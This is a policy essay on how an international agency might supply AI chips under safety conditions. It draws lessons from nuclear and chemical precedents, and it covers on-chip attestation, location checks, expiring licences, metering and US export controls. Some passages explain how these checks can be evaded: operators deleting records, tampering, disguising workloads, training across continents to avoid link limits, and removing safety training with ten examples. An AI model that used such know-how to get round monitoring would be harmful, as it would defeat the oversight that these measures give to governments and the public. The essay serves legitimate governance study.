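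The National Security Archive's *Canada “Unsettled” by 1968 Discovery that India Might be Developing “Nuclear Device”* shows that Canadian experts were already worried in 1968 about what they had found at the reactor. The Indian news site Firstpost reports that they told American diplomats the fuel had spent so little time in the reactor that its plutonium was weapons-grade. They thought India could make up to 12 kilograms a year. India meanwhile insisted that peaceful purposes included peaceful explosions.

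The two suppliers had six years to act on this. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a diplomatic cable from the day of India's nuclear test, records that the United States reminded India in 1970 that it did not accept explosives as a peaceful use of American heavy water. It also quotes a Canadian regulator's 1972 opinion that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called it peaceful. India has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). American intelligence reviewers later criticised their own analysts for "waffling judgments" and not following up leads, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

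Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and supplier states set up a group to coordinate their export controls. But Canada could not take back the CIRUS reactor it had supplied, which kept running until 2010. Arms Control Wonk (2005) reports that CIRUS was India's main source of plutonium for weapons until a larger Indian reactor, Dhruva, began operating in the 1980s.

An agreement on chips could easily repeat the mistake about peaceful explosions. If it only requires the recipient to use the chips for "safety research", the recipient can train a model to break into computer systems and call the work a safety test, since honest testers do train such models. The agreement would have to name the forbidden activities, and the supplier would have to object at the first sign that the recipient interprets the terms differently, preferably before the next delivery.

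### The reactors promised to North Korea

In North Korea the suppliers took the opposite approach and held back the most sensitive parts. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, totalling about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. It would also provide 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. In return, North Korea would immediately freeze its existing plutonium programme, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and eventually dismantle the plants. Light-water reactors also make plutonium, but it is harder for a state to get weapons-grade material out of them unnoticed. They also run on enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import.

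The United States, South Korea and Japan set up an organisation to build the reactors. North Korea would receive the key nuclear components only after it fully complied with its IAEA safeguards agreement, which meant accounting for plutonium it had already made. Work fell years behind, and builders poured the first concrete for a reactor only in August 2002. Two months later the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The organisation formally ended the project in 2006, after spending about $1.5 billion on it. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test that October.

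People still disagree about who broke the bargain first. North Korea complained of the delays, and the Americans complained of the enrichment. The freeze kept the known plutonium plants shut for eight years, and North Korea received no reactor. A chip agency could stage its deliveries in the same way, sending the building equipment and the first hundred chips and holding back the rest until inspections had gone well. But a recipient that has already given something up will lose patience if the equipment is years late. The large suppliers would have to pay for the promised equipment on time, even after a change of government.

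### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

In 2019 the IAEA finally acquired its own stock of low-enriched uranium, which it keeps at Ust-Kamenogorsk in eastern Kazakhstan. The store holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to make fuel for a typical large reactor. The Board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, and eight years later the agency signed contracts to buy the uranium from Kazakhstan's state nuclear company and the French company Orano. The purchase was the largest in the agency's history, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA buys LEU for fuel bank*. Donors provided about $150 million to set the bank up and run it for at least twenty years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, gave $50 million with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, and most of the rest came from governments and the European Union.

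The bank is insurance for states that rely on imported fuel and might otherwise want their own enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank*, it sells only to a state that has lost its normal supply through exceptional circumstances and cannot get fuel by other means. The state must also have a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that the IAEA must have found no diversion of declared material there, and that the Board must not be considering any safeguards problem with that state.

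The agency's director general decides whether a buyer qualifies. Rautenbach had favoured this arrangement because a Board vote could bring back the politics that had cut off the fuel. He also wanted the criteria to be the same for all states and settled in advance. A chip agency could adopt both ideas, though a supplier state that had just refused a licence would be unlikely to let an international official reverse its decision.

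No state is known to have bought fuel from the bank. The bank may still have reassured governments, as insurance reassures people who never claim on it, but it is hard to show that any government gave up an enrichment plant because of it. The store was not full until nine years after the Board's decision. The uranium lost none of its usefulness in that time, but AI chips would. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $150 million would buy roughly 4,800 H100s, which would be worth little more than scrap after nine years in a warehouse.

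### Did civilian help spread weapons programmes?

Political scientists have compared many countries to find out whether nuclear assistance generally leads to bombs, because one reactor in India can't show that. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000, using statistical models to compare states year by year and allow for other influences, such as military disputes. States with more agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that the technology and training make a bomb cheaper and more tempting, even for a government that had no plan to build one when it signed.

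In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own technical assistance, which is closer to a supply clause. They found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making, enriching and reprocessing fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. This evidence does not implicate the agency's cancer clinics and farm projects. Law and Ho (2023) cite both studies in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, in discussing whether an AI body should both promote and control a technology.

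Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a state more technically capable of building them. But he argues that it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to discover, and that the state has more to lose from sanctions because its programme relies on imported fuel and equipment.

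These results conflict less than they seem to, because signing agreements, receiving particular kinds of help, and running power stations are different things. A state can sign many agreements and never build a power reactor. Some governments also wanted a bomb first and then sought civilian help as cover, which would produce a correlation in all the studies even if the help made no difference. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't remove it. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so coding a few cases differently can change a result considerably, and a large percentage increase in the risk may still leave it small.

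The finding about the fuel cycle is probably the most useful one for chips, because it suggests that the agency should worry less about the total amount of help than about equipment and skills close to the forbidden activity. Helping a country's engineers train a frontier model on thousands of linked chips is much closer to that activity than teaching them to run language tests. Miller's argument gives some reason to think that supply could even restrain a recipient if it needs regular replacements and has inspectors on site.

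### Protective goods under the chemical convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a supply clause for equipment useful mainly for defence. Article X defines assistance as protection against chemical weapons, including detectors and alarms, protective clothing, decontamination equipment, medical antidotes and advice. Every member has to contribute in at least one of three ways: paying into a voluntary fund, signing an agreement with the OPCW to provide help on request, or declaring what it could provide in an emergency. Article XI separately covers ordinary trade in chemicals, which some supplier states restrict through their own group.

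Unlike the fuel bank, the OPCW must meet short deadlines when a member asks for help. A member can ask if it believes somebody has used chemical weapons against it, or if another state threatens to. The director-general must pass the request on to all members immediately and open an investigation within 24 hours. The first report is due within 72 hours, though investigators can ask for more time. The executive council then has 24 hours to decide, by simple majority, whether to provide further help. In an obvious emergency with victims, the director-general can send supplies without waiting for the vote.

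The OPCW also supports the peaceful uses of chemistry. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts this support among the benefits that encourage states to take part. Supplying protective goods carries fewer risks than supplying a reactor because a missing gas mask doesn't help anyone make a chemical weapon. There is still some risk, since an army with good protective suits can use chemical weapons more safely. The nearest equivalent for AI would be equipment for security and verification, such as seals, monitoring devices and tools for protecting hospitals or power grids against AI-assisted attacks. An agency could send these quickly and with light conditions, but they wouldn't help the universities that wanted to train a language model.

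### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips become obsolete much faster than reactors do. CIRUS ran for fifty years, while a training cluster is well behind newer ones after three or four. This is why Belfield expects the threat of cutting off chips to work, but it also means a right of recall does little unless the agency uses it quickly. A state that stalls for two years can get most of the benefit of the chips before returning them.

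AI chips and enriched uranium also have different owners. In the early 1970s all international transfers of enriched uranium went through governments, so the IAEA could arrange its supplies by signing agreements with three of them. Companies design and make AI chips and own most of them, so a government that promises ten thousand to an agency will first have to buy them or force someone to sell. If a company changes its products or gives priority to a larger customer, the agency could receive no hardware even though its treaty is still valid.

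Inspectors of AI hardware would also lack some of the best evidence available to nuclear inspectors. Nuclear work sheds tiny particles, and a cloth wiped across a surface can reveal enrichment or reprocessing long after the operators have cleaned the room. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium. Training a forbidden model uses electricity and leaves computer records, but operators can delete the records. Training doesn't use up the chips or change how they look, and the finished model fits on a few disks.

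Hatz and her coauthor note that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. A laboratory can measure how much of a uranium sample is the explosive isotope, and states can agree on 20% as a dividing line. No measurement of a chip shows whether its next job will be dangerous, and the size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

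## Chips designed to limit their own use

Looking at a chip doesn't reveal how it has been used, so engineers have proposed building monitoring, and sometimes enforcement, into the chip itself. To be safer to supply than an ordinary chip, a governed chip would have to prove its identity remotely, show roughly where it is, record the amount and type of computation it performs, or stop working when the agency withdraws permission. It would have to keep doing this for years in a building the recipient controls.

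No chip on sale does all of this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism exists as a product or a working prototype. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research, one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Ansari based the ratings on published work, without testing any hardware, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

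| Function | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of a chip's identity and software | Near-term; requires R&D to withstand a hostile state | On sale |
| Attestation of the work a chip has done | Requires R&D | Proposed |
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term | Prototype; Nvidia is developing its own version |
| Licence that expires unless renewed | Requires R&D | Proposed for AI chips |
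| Limit on links, built into the chip | Speculative | Proposed |
| Tamper-resistant meter | Requires R&D | Proposed; ordinary counters are on sale |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates | Prototype |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | Proposed |

### Secure start-up and attestation

Attestation depends on a secret key that the manufacturer fuses into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, has the manufacturer's signature. It can then measure its own configuration, sign the result with the secret key and send it to someone who knows the expected result.

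Nvidia checks chip firmware through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners of its data-centre chips. A small program on each server collects signed measurements from the chips and sends them to Nvidia, which compares them with reference values for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

A pass would show the agency in the invented case that a genuine chip with a known identity was running approved firmware that day, but not what program was running on top of it. If 940 of the thousand chips passed and sixty did not report, those sixty might be broken, switched off or sold, and someone would have to go and check.

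The service monitors Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 has its own attestation functions, built for cloud customers who want to keep their data from the cloud operator, but an agency that bought older chips would have to use those functions without the service. It would probably want to run the verification itself in any case, because an American company currently receives the evidence and decides whether the chip passes.

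Attesting to the work a chip has done is much harder. In principle, a protected area of the chip could show that a developer ran a particular safety test, or kept a training run below a limit, without revealing the model or the data. But according to the studies Ansari reviewed, the protected mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover jobs that used several GPUs. Nvidia planned to add this, and an agency would need it, since large training runs use thousands of GPUs.

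### Location from signal delay

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known place, the landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the landmark. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so if the signal went by fibre all the way, the chip is within about 1,000 km.

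The chip is probably much closer than this limit, because cables take detours, and network equipment and the chip's own calculations take time. If the equipment and calculations take 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km by fibre, but the server can't measure how long they took. Extra delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the limit holds even if the operator tries to falsify the chip's location, as long as only that chip can produce its signature.

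The agency gets a circle on a map, and the chip could be anywhere inside it. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km covers about three million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. Other landmarks give other circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap. This may rule out a forbidden country, but if the overlap crosses a border, the chip could be on either side. If the agency knows where a cluster should be, it can locate the chip more precisely by putting a landmark nearby, since a reply within one millisecond would place the chip within 150 km of that landmark.

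The imprecision offers some privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes FlexHEG, a design in which a second processor monitors the AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Such a device could calculate its own position and report only that it is in a permitted area. It could also deliberately delay its answers so that the measurement confirms the right region but little more.

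The most detailed early study is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It found that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap. Ansari gives its estimate as less than $1 million over several years for several dozen landmarks. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have significant shortcomings that advocates have neglected. CSET recommends following up the leads with physical inspections and having a trusted third party with no conflict of interest run the servers.

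In March 2026 the US Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip tracking proposed in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to an MIT Technology Review story summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster has a bill to promote, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) supports him. It reports that a rudimentary version of the tracking already works on the H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a check based on communication delays between a chip and Nvidia's own servers.

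Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, which now looks too pessimistic. Its stronger objection is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who controls it or what it is used for. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's regional customers, or it could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. A location check could help a supply agency show that a borrowed chip had left the country, but it couldn't show that the operator was renting the chip to a forbidden customer over the internet.

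### Licences that expire

An expiring licence would let the agency withdraw the use of equipment without entering the building, which the IAEA has never been able to do. The licence is a digital permission, signed by the agency, that sets an expiry date, a maximum number of operations, or both. The chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware, and counts the operations it performs. When the date passes or the maximum is reached, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

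*Resourced Authority* (2026) separates the slow decision to grant a licence from the fast counting on the chip, which needs no network connection. A broken undersea cable would not stop the universities' work as long as their licence was valid. The licence's budget has to be in units that hardware can count, such as operations or running time, so a licence cannot specify "safety research". For a month's work at 40% of maximum speed, each of the thousand chips would need a budget of about 10^21 operations.

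Under a scheme from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, a chip without a valid licence would fall back to 1% of its performance rather than stop completely, Ansari reports. A thousand such chips would then do the work of ten, which might keep a few services running but would be useless for a large training run. Intel already sells some processor features by licence. Another design, by James Petrie, spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip. Ten thousand of them, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

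Licences would make stolen chips less valuable, since a buyer would soon need a renewal. They do much less to prevent misuse by the licensed user, who can use a valid budget for a forbidden job as easily as for a permitted one. Enforcing an expiry date also requires a reliable clock on the chip, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists among the parts that the second processor in a FlexHEG device would need.

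### Limits on links between chips

Chips that train a large model together have to keep combining their results, which requires very fast links. Answering a user's question usually takes one chip or a small group. Limiting the speed of these links would therefore hinder large training runs more than ordinary use. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a request for comment by the US export-control bureau, would allow fast links inside an approved group of chips but less than one gigabyte a second to any chip outside it.

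How much this would slow a training run depends on how often the chips have to communicate. A model with 10 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending it over the restricted link would take 20 seconds, so chips that had to do this after every few seconds of computation would spend most of their time waiting.

But startups have trained models of up to this size across continents, at ordinary internet speeds, by letting each group of chips work alone for longer. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the groups combined results only once every 38 minutes, and 20 seconds is less than 1% of that. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. Ansari also found no analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without harming other large-scale scientific computing.

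A supply agency could impose a crude limit without designing a new chip by leaving the fast network equipment out of the delivery. The universities could still run their language tests and apply for the network equipment when they were ready to train. Inspectors would look for switches and cables that the agency had not supplied. Like a limit on training, this would not stop the recipient from running a dangerous model it had downloaded.

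### Metering and classifying the work

A meter counts the operations a chip performs, so nobody has to rely on the operator's logs. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, traffic between chips and power. Its designers meant them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile operator. A FlexHEG device would count operations in its second processor, which would monitor all instructions and data going into and out of the AI chip. This meter would be easier to protect, but everything would have to pass through the second processor, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much that would slow the chip.

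Even a trustworthy total of operations would not show what they were used for. If the hypothetical country's cluster performs 10^24 operations in a month, that could be one training run at the limit in MIRI's drafts, a hundred small ones, or a month of answering questions. To distinguish these, the agency would have to know which operations belonged to the same job, even when the job moved from one set of chips to another.

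Classification software tries to recognise what kind of work the chips are doing from signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are, without looking at the user's data. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, the software would produce many false alarms. Suppose the universities run a thousand jobs a month, ten of them training runs, and the software is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. It would flag about fifty harmless jobs along with nine or ten real training runs. The 95% figure also comes from data centres whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work.

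Some dangerous computing jobs use too little compute for any meter to single them out. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined a commercial model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A compute limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent nearly every other use of the chip.

### The backdoor objection

Chipmakers and recipient states both have reasons to dislike these functions. In 2025 China's cyberspace regulator accused Nvidia of building kill switches and extensive tracking into its chips. According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, the allegations centred on the H20, a version of the H100 modified for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the accusation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued that nobody should build such features. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control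 for the parking brake of a car it has sold. It also cited the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government access to them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence in the system.

Nvidia's argument doesn't depend on its commercial interest in keeping the trust of customers worldwide. A key that can disable a cluster of a thousand chips is worth stealing, and an agency that supplied a hundred such clusters would have to guard keys that could stop all of them. The argument is much weaker against attestation and location checks, which report on a chip but can't stop it. A breach of the agency's records would still be harmful, because it would reveal where chips were and what firmware they ran, but the chips would keep running.

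Nvidia distinguishes hardwired controls from optional software that the user controls. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, a previously optional software service, for "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for American export audits. The program on the customer's server cannot change the server's settings, and its source code is public, so customers can check what it sends. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time. Even if each counted as three H100s, that would be less than 2% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's world total.

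Open designs are one answer to distrust. Petrie and his coauthors recommend that the second processor in a FlexHEG device use published security designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that any government's engineers can look for hidden functions. But publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so a recipient would also want to take apart a few chips from each delivery and compare them with the drawings. A poor country would probably need help from the agency or a friendly laboratory.

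Another answer is to divide control of the licences among several governments. Suppose five governments hold signing keys. If all five have to sign each renewal, any one of them can shut the cluster down by doing nothing, which leaves the recipient worse off than with a single supplier. If three signatures are enough, the licence lapses only when at least three governments withhold theirs, but any three can also renew it over the objections of the other two after a serious breach. Ansari reports that no prototype exists for this kind of shared control over training runs, and that nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what would happen if one failed to respond.

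Ansari doubts that engineering can remove the political objection. Even Petrie and his coauthors concede that states would see fully automatic enforcement on the chip as a violation of sovereignty. A recipient might accept a location check that confirms only the country but refuse a licence that a foreign official must renew every month.

### Tampering and time

No one has shown that a governed chip could withstand attack by a state that has physical possession of it and plenty of time. The protections on present chips mainly keep cloud customers' work separate, and the RAND report warned that they don't protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. Petrie and his coauthors expect early FlexHEG devices to compromise on security, and think a high standard of physical protection could take several years.

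Ansari therefore argues for a more modest standard, similar to the IAEA's. Tampering should cost a company more than complying would, and it should leave evidence if a state does it. Altering the thousands of chips in a cluster one at a time would be very slow and expensive, even for a state. Evidence of tampering is only useful if somebody finds it, so governed chips would still need inspectors.

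Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, and that another four years would pass before enough chips in use had it. A supply agency could avoid most of the second wait, because only its own deliveries would need the meter. The first would be harder to avoid, because no manufacturer is likely to design a chip for an order of a thousand. The agency would therefore depend on functions that manufacturers were already adding for other customers or under a supplier state's laws. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that chip location tracking and automatic reporting require agreements that include the major hardware manufacturers as well as states.

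## Export controls and the source of the chips

The agency could buy advanced chips from very few suppliers. Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the AI chips in use outside China. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, with memory from two South Korean firms and one American one. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most precise machines for printing the circuits. A treaty could oblige the agency to supply chips, but these companies would still need their own governments' permission to sell to it. American export controls also still apply to a chip after its sale, so the agency might need an American licence to deliver a chip and another to move it years later.

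### One shipment, step by step

Suppose the agency, headquartered in Geneva, orders a thousand Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and lends them to the invented country's universities. Three years later, it wants to move them to another member state.

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers the chips even if they never enter the United States. The rule applies to a product made abroad if it meets set technical criteria, as advanced AI chips do, and is either the direct product of certain American technology or software or made in a factory whose major equipment is such a product. Since chipmakers everywhere rely on American design software and machines, the rule covers almost every advanced AI chip. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that the rule still applied to shipments to any country after the latest changes in November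 2026.

Chip factories have to recognise which chips US export controls cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses these exports, gave them a rule of thumb in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). If a customer has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) is very probably covered. A later rule, summarised in Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector*, presumes that advanced processors leaving a factory or packaging plant are controlled data-centre chips unless the company can show otherwise.

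| Step | American decision, December 2026 | Decisions by other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sends the design to Taiwan | Usually no licence | None |
| The chips leave Taiwan for the recipient state | Licence if the recipient is on a list of risky destinations | Taiwan may require a permit for strategic goods |
| The universities install and use them | No new licence if the user and purpose are as declared | The recipient admits the chips under its own import law |
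| A new user takes over, or a foreign company rents time on them | Licence for some users, countries and purposes | The recipient may have its own rules |
| The agency moves them to another member | New licence if that member is on a list | The first state lets them leave and the second admits them |

Whether the invented country needs an American licence depends on which country it is. The United States requires one to export AI chips to most countries on three lists, which roughly cover national-security concerns, missile proliferation and arms embargoes. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Many other countries could buy a thousand chips without a licence, provided nothing about the buyer or the purpose was suspicious. In those countries, the agency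 would mainly help by paying for the chips and finding a seller.

In the five added countries, an international agency could be worse off than a company. Chips sent there for a firm with American headquarters need no licence if the exporter files reports. Microsoft could therefore equip its own data centre in Brazil without a licence, but the agency would need one to equip a Brazilian university.

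BIS also considers where the buyer is headquartered. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries need a licence wherever they are (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). An agency headquartered in Geneva would avoid this problem, but one headquartered in Beijing could need a licence for every American-designed chip it bought, even for delivery to a country that could have bought the same chip freely.

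American law can apply to the chips again after they are installed, even if nobody moves them. A change of user or purpose inside a country counts as a transfer, which may need its own licence. If their country was on one of the lists, the universities might need a licence to hand the cluster to the interior ministry. BIS has also warned, in guidance on AI training, that Americans may need permission for work that could help train models for organisations based in arms-embargoed countries. American engineers on the agency's staff might therefore need permission to repair a cluster there.

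Moving the chips to another member is a re-export, and whether the agency needs a licence depends on where the second country falls on the lists. This weakens the right of recall that a supply clause would probably contain. The agency could bring the chips back to Geneva without US permission, but it might have to leave them in storage if BIS refused a licence to send them to the next state in the queue.

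Taiwan has its own list of strategic goods and its own list of foreign buyers for whom its exporters need a permit. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list of buyers. Taiwan and the United States usually agree on which buyers to restrict, but the agency would still have to meet both countries' requirements.

### What the United States allowed and withdrew

For four months in 2025, American regulations contained a promise somewhat like a supply clause. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January, in its last week in office. The rule would have extended export licensing requirements to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies and for buyers that accepted security conditions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, those "willing to abide by certain safety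 and security mitigations" would get access to the most advanced American models and the large clusters needed to train them.

A separate exception for small orders set its limit in total processing performance (TPP), an American unit. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100, that is 990 times 16, or about 15,800. The exception allowed most buyers 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, which would have been enough for the invented country's entire cluster.

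Companies and allied governments protested the rule. In May 2025, just before exporters would have had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it only in November 2026. Buyers who had planned around the exceptions had no claim against anyone, because the promise was in US regulations, which the next administration was free to drop. A treaty would make such a promise harder to withdraw.

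The repeal came in the same document as new limits on remote access. BIS (2026) said the document was meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", which has been the administration's term for all AI, however capable, since a recent executive order. The term therefore doesn't mean what MIRI means by superintelligence.

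From 2009 until then, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken the view that a cloud service was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to import them. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. It exempts the recommendation software that online shops and social media companies use.

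The invented country's thousand chips amount to nearly 16 million TPP. If the universities rented the whole cluster to a Chinese company, they would need an American licence, even though the chips had not moved and the universities had never dealt with an American seller. Morrison Foerster explains that the control still applies after American chips have been built into a foreign-made machine. Mixing American chips with others, as India mixed the fuel in CIRUS, would therefore not end the obligation. Splitting the work between linked sites would not end it either. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion, so a recipient state could lose its access to chips through carelessness at one data centre.

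The threshold would let an agency offer time on machines instead of hardware. A university in an arms-embargoed member state would need a licence to import a single H100, but under the new rule it could use several hundred remotely without a licence, as long as sanctions and the controls on weapons work didn't forbid it. For some members, remote access might be the only help the agency could legally give.

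### Sales to China

The United States will allow the sale to China of some chips that it once refused, on terms meant to protect American buyers. President Trump announced the change in December 2025, and it took effect on 15 January 2026 through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS used to presume that it would refuse applications for chips like Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing speed and more memory. It now reviews them case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, chips qualify for this review if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, about a third more than an H100's, and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips exceed both limits.

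Under the policy published in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the product and that making it for China will not take factory capacity away from them. The buyer must show that its security procedures are adequate, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The easier policy covers only exports from American territory, so a chip made in Taiwan must travel to the United States first, where it would presumably incur a 25% import tariff, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

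BIS still refuses re-exports by default. It would probably turn down a request from the agency to move used H200s from the invented country to a Chinese university, even though it might let Nvidia send new ones from California. The certificates would also be awkward for an agency to imitate, because they protect American buyers from a shortage, while a supply agency exists to serve states that cannot compete with those buyers.

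### An export programme and a tracking bill

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete American AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for particular countries or regions. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, but they must still comply with export controls. A package like this would solve some of the invented country's practical problems because it would include cables and software as well as processors. But the programme exists to get other countries to use American technology. It does not require buyers to limit training as the treaty drafts do, and the supplier chooses its customers. An agency could perhaps lend the money for such a package and attach its own safety conditions.

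In December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. According to Newsroom America, the act allows for data centre inspections, company statements, or signals that reveal a chip's location. On 9 December, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that negotiators had put it into the annual defence bill, along with two other chip export measures. Both chambers still had to vote, and Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new controls within days.

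The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It covers chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", so it would apply to an agency's deliveries unless Congress exempted them. Rehman (2026) complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, and that an operator who knows the date can move anything incriminating beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports the complaint. The bill also lets the department choose among the methods, so the law could take effect without any location check. An agency that already made surprise visits could offer its inspection reports as the evidence the department wants.

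### Access through alliances

The United States has begun to organise the supply chain among friendly countries. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica to secure the minerals, factories, energy and chips on which AI depends. On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signers as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

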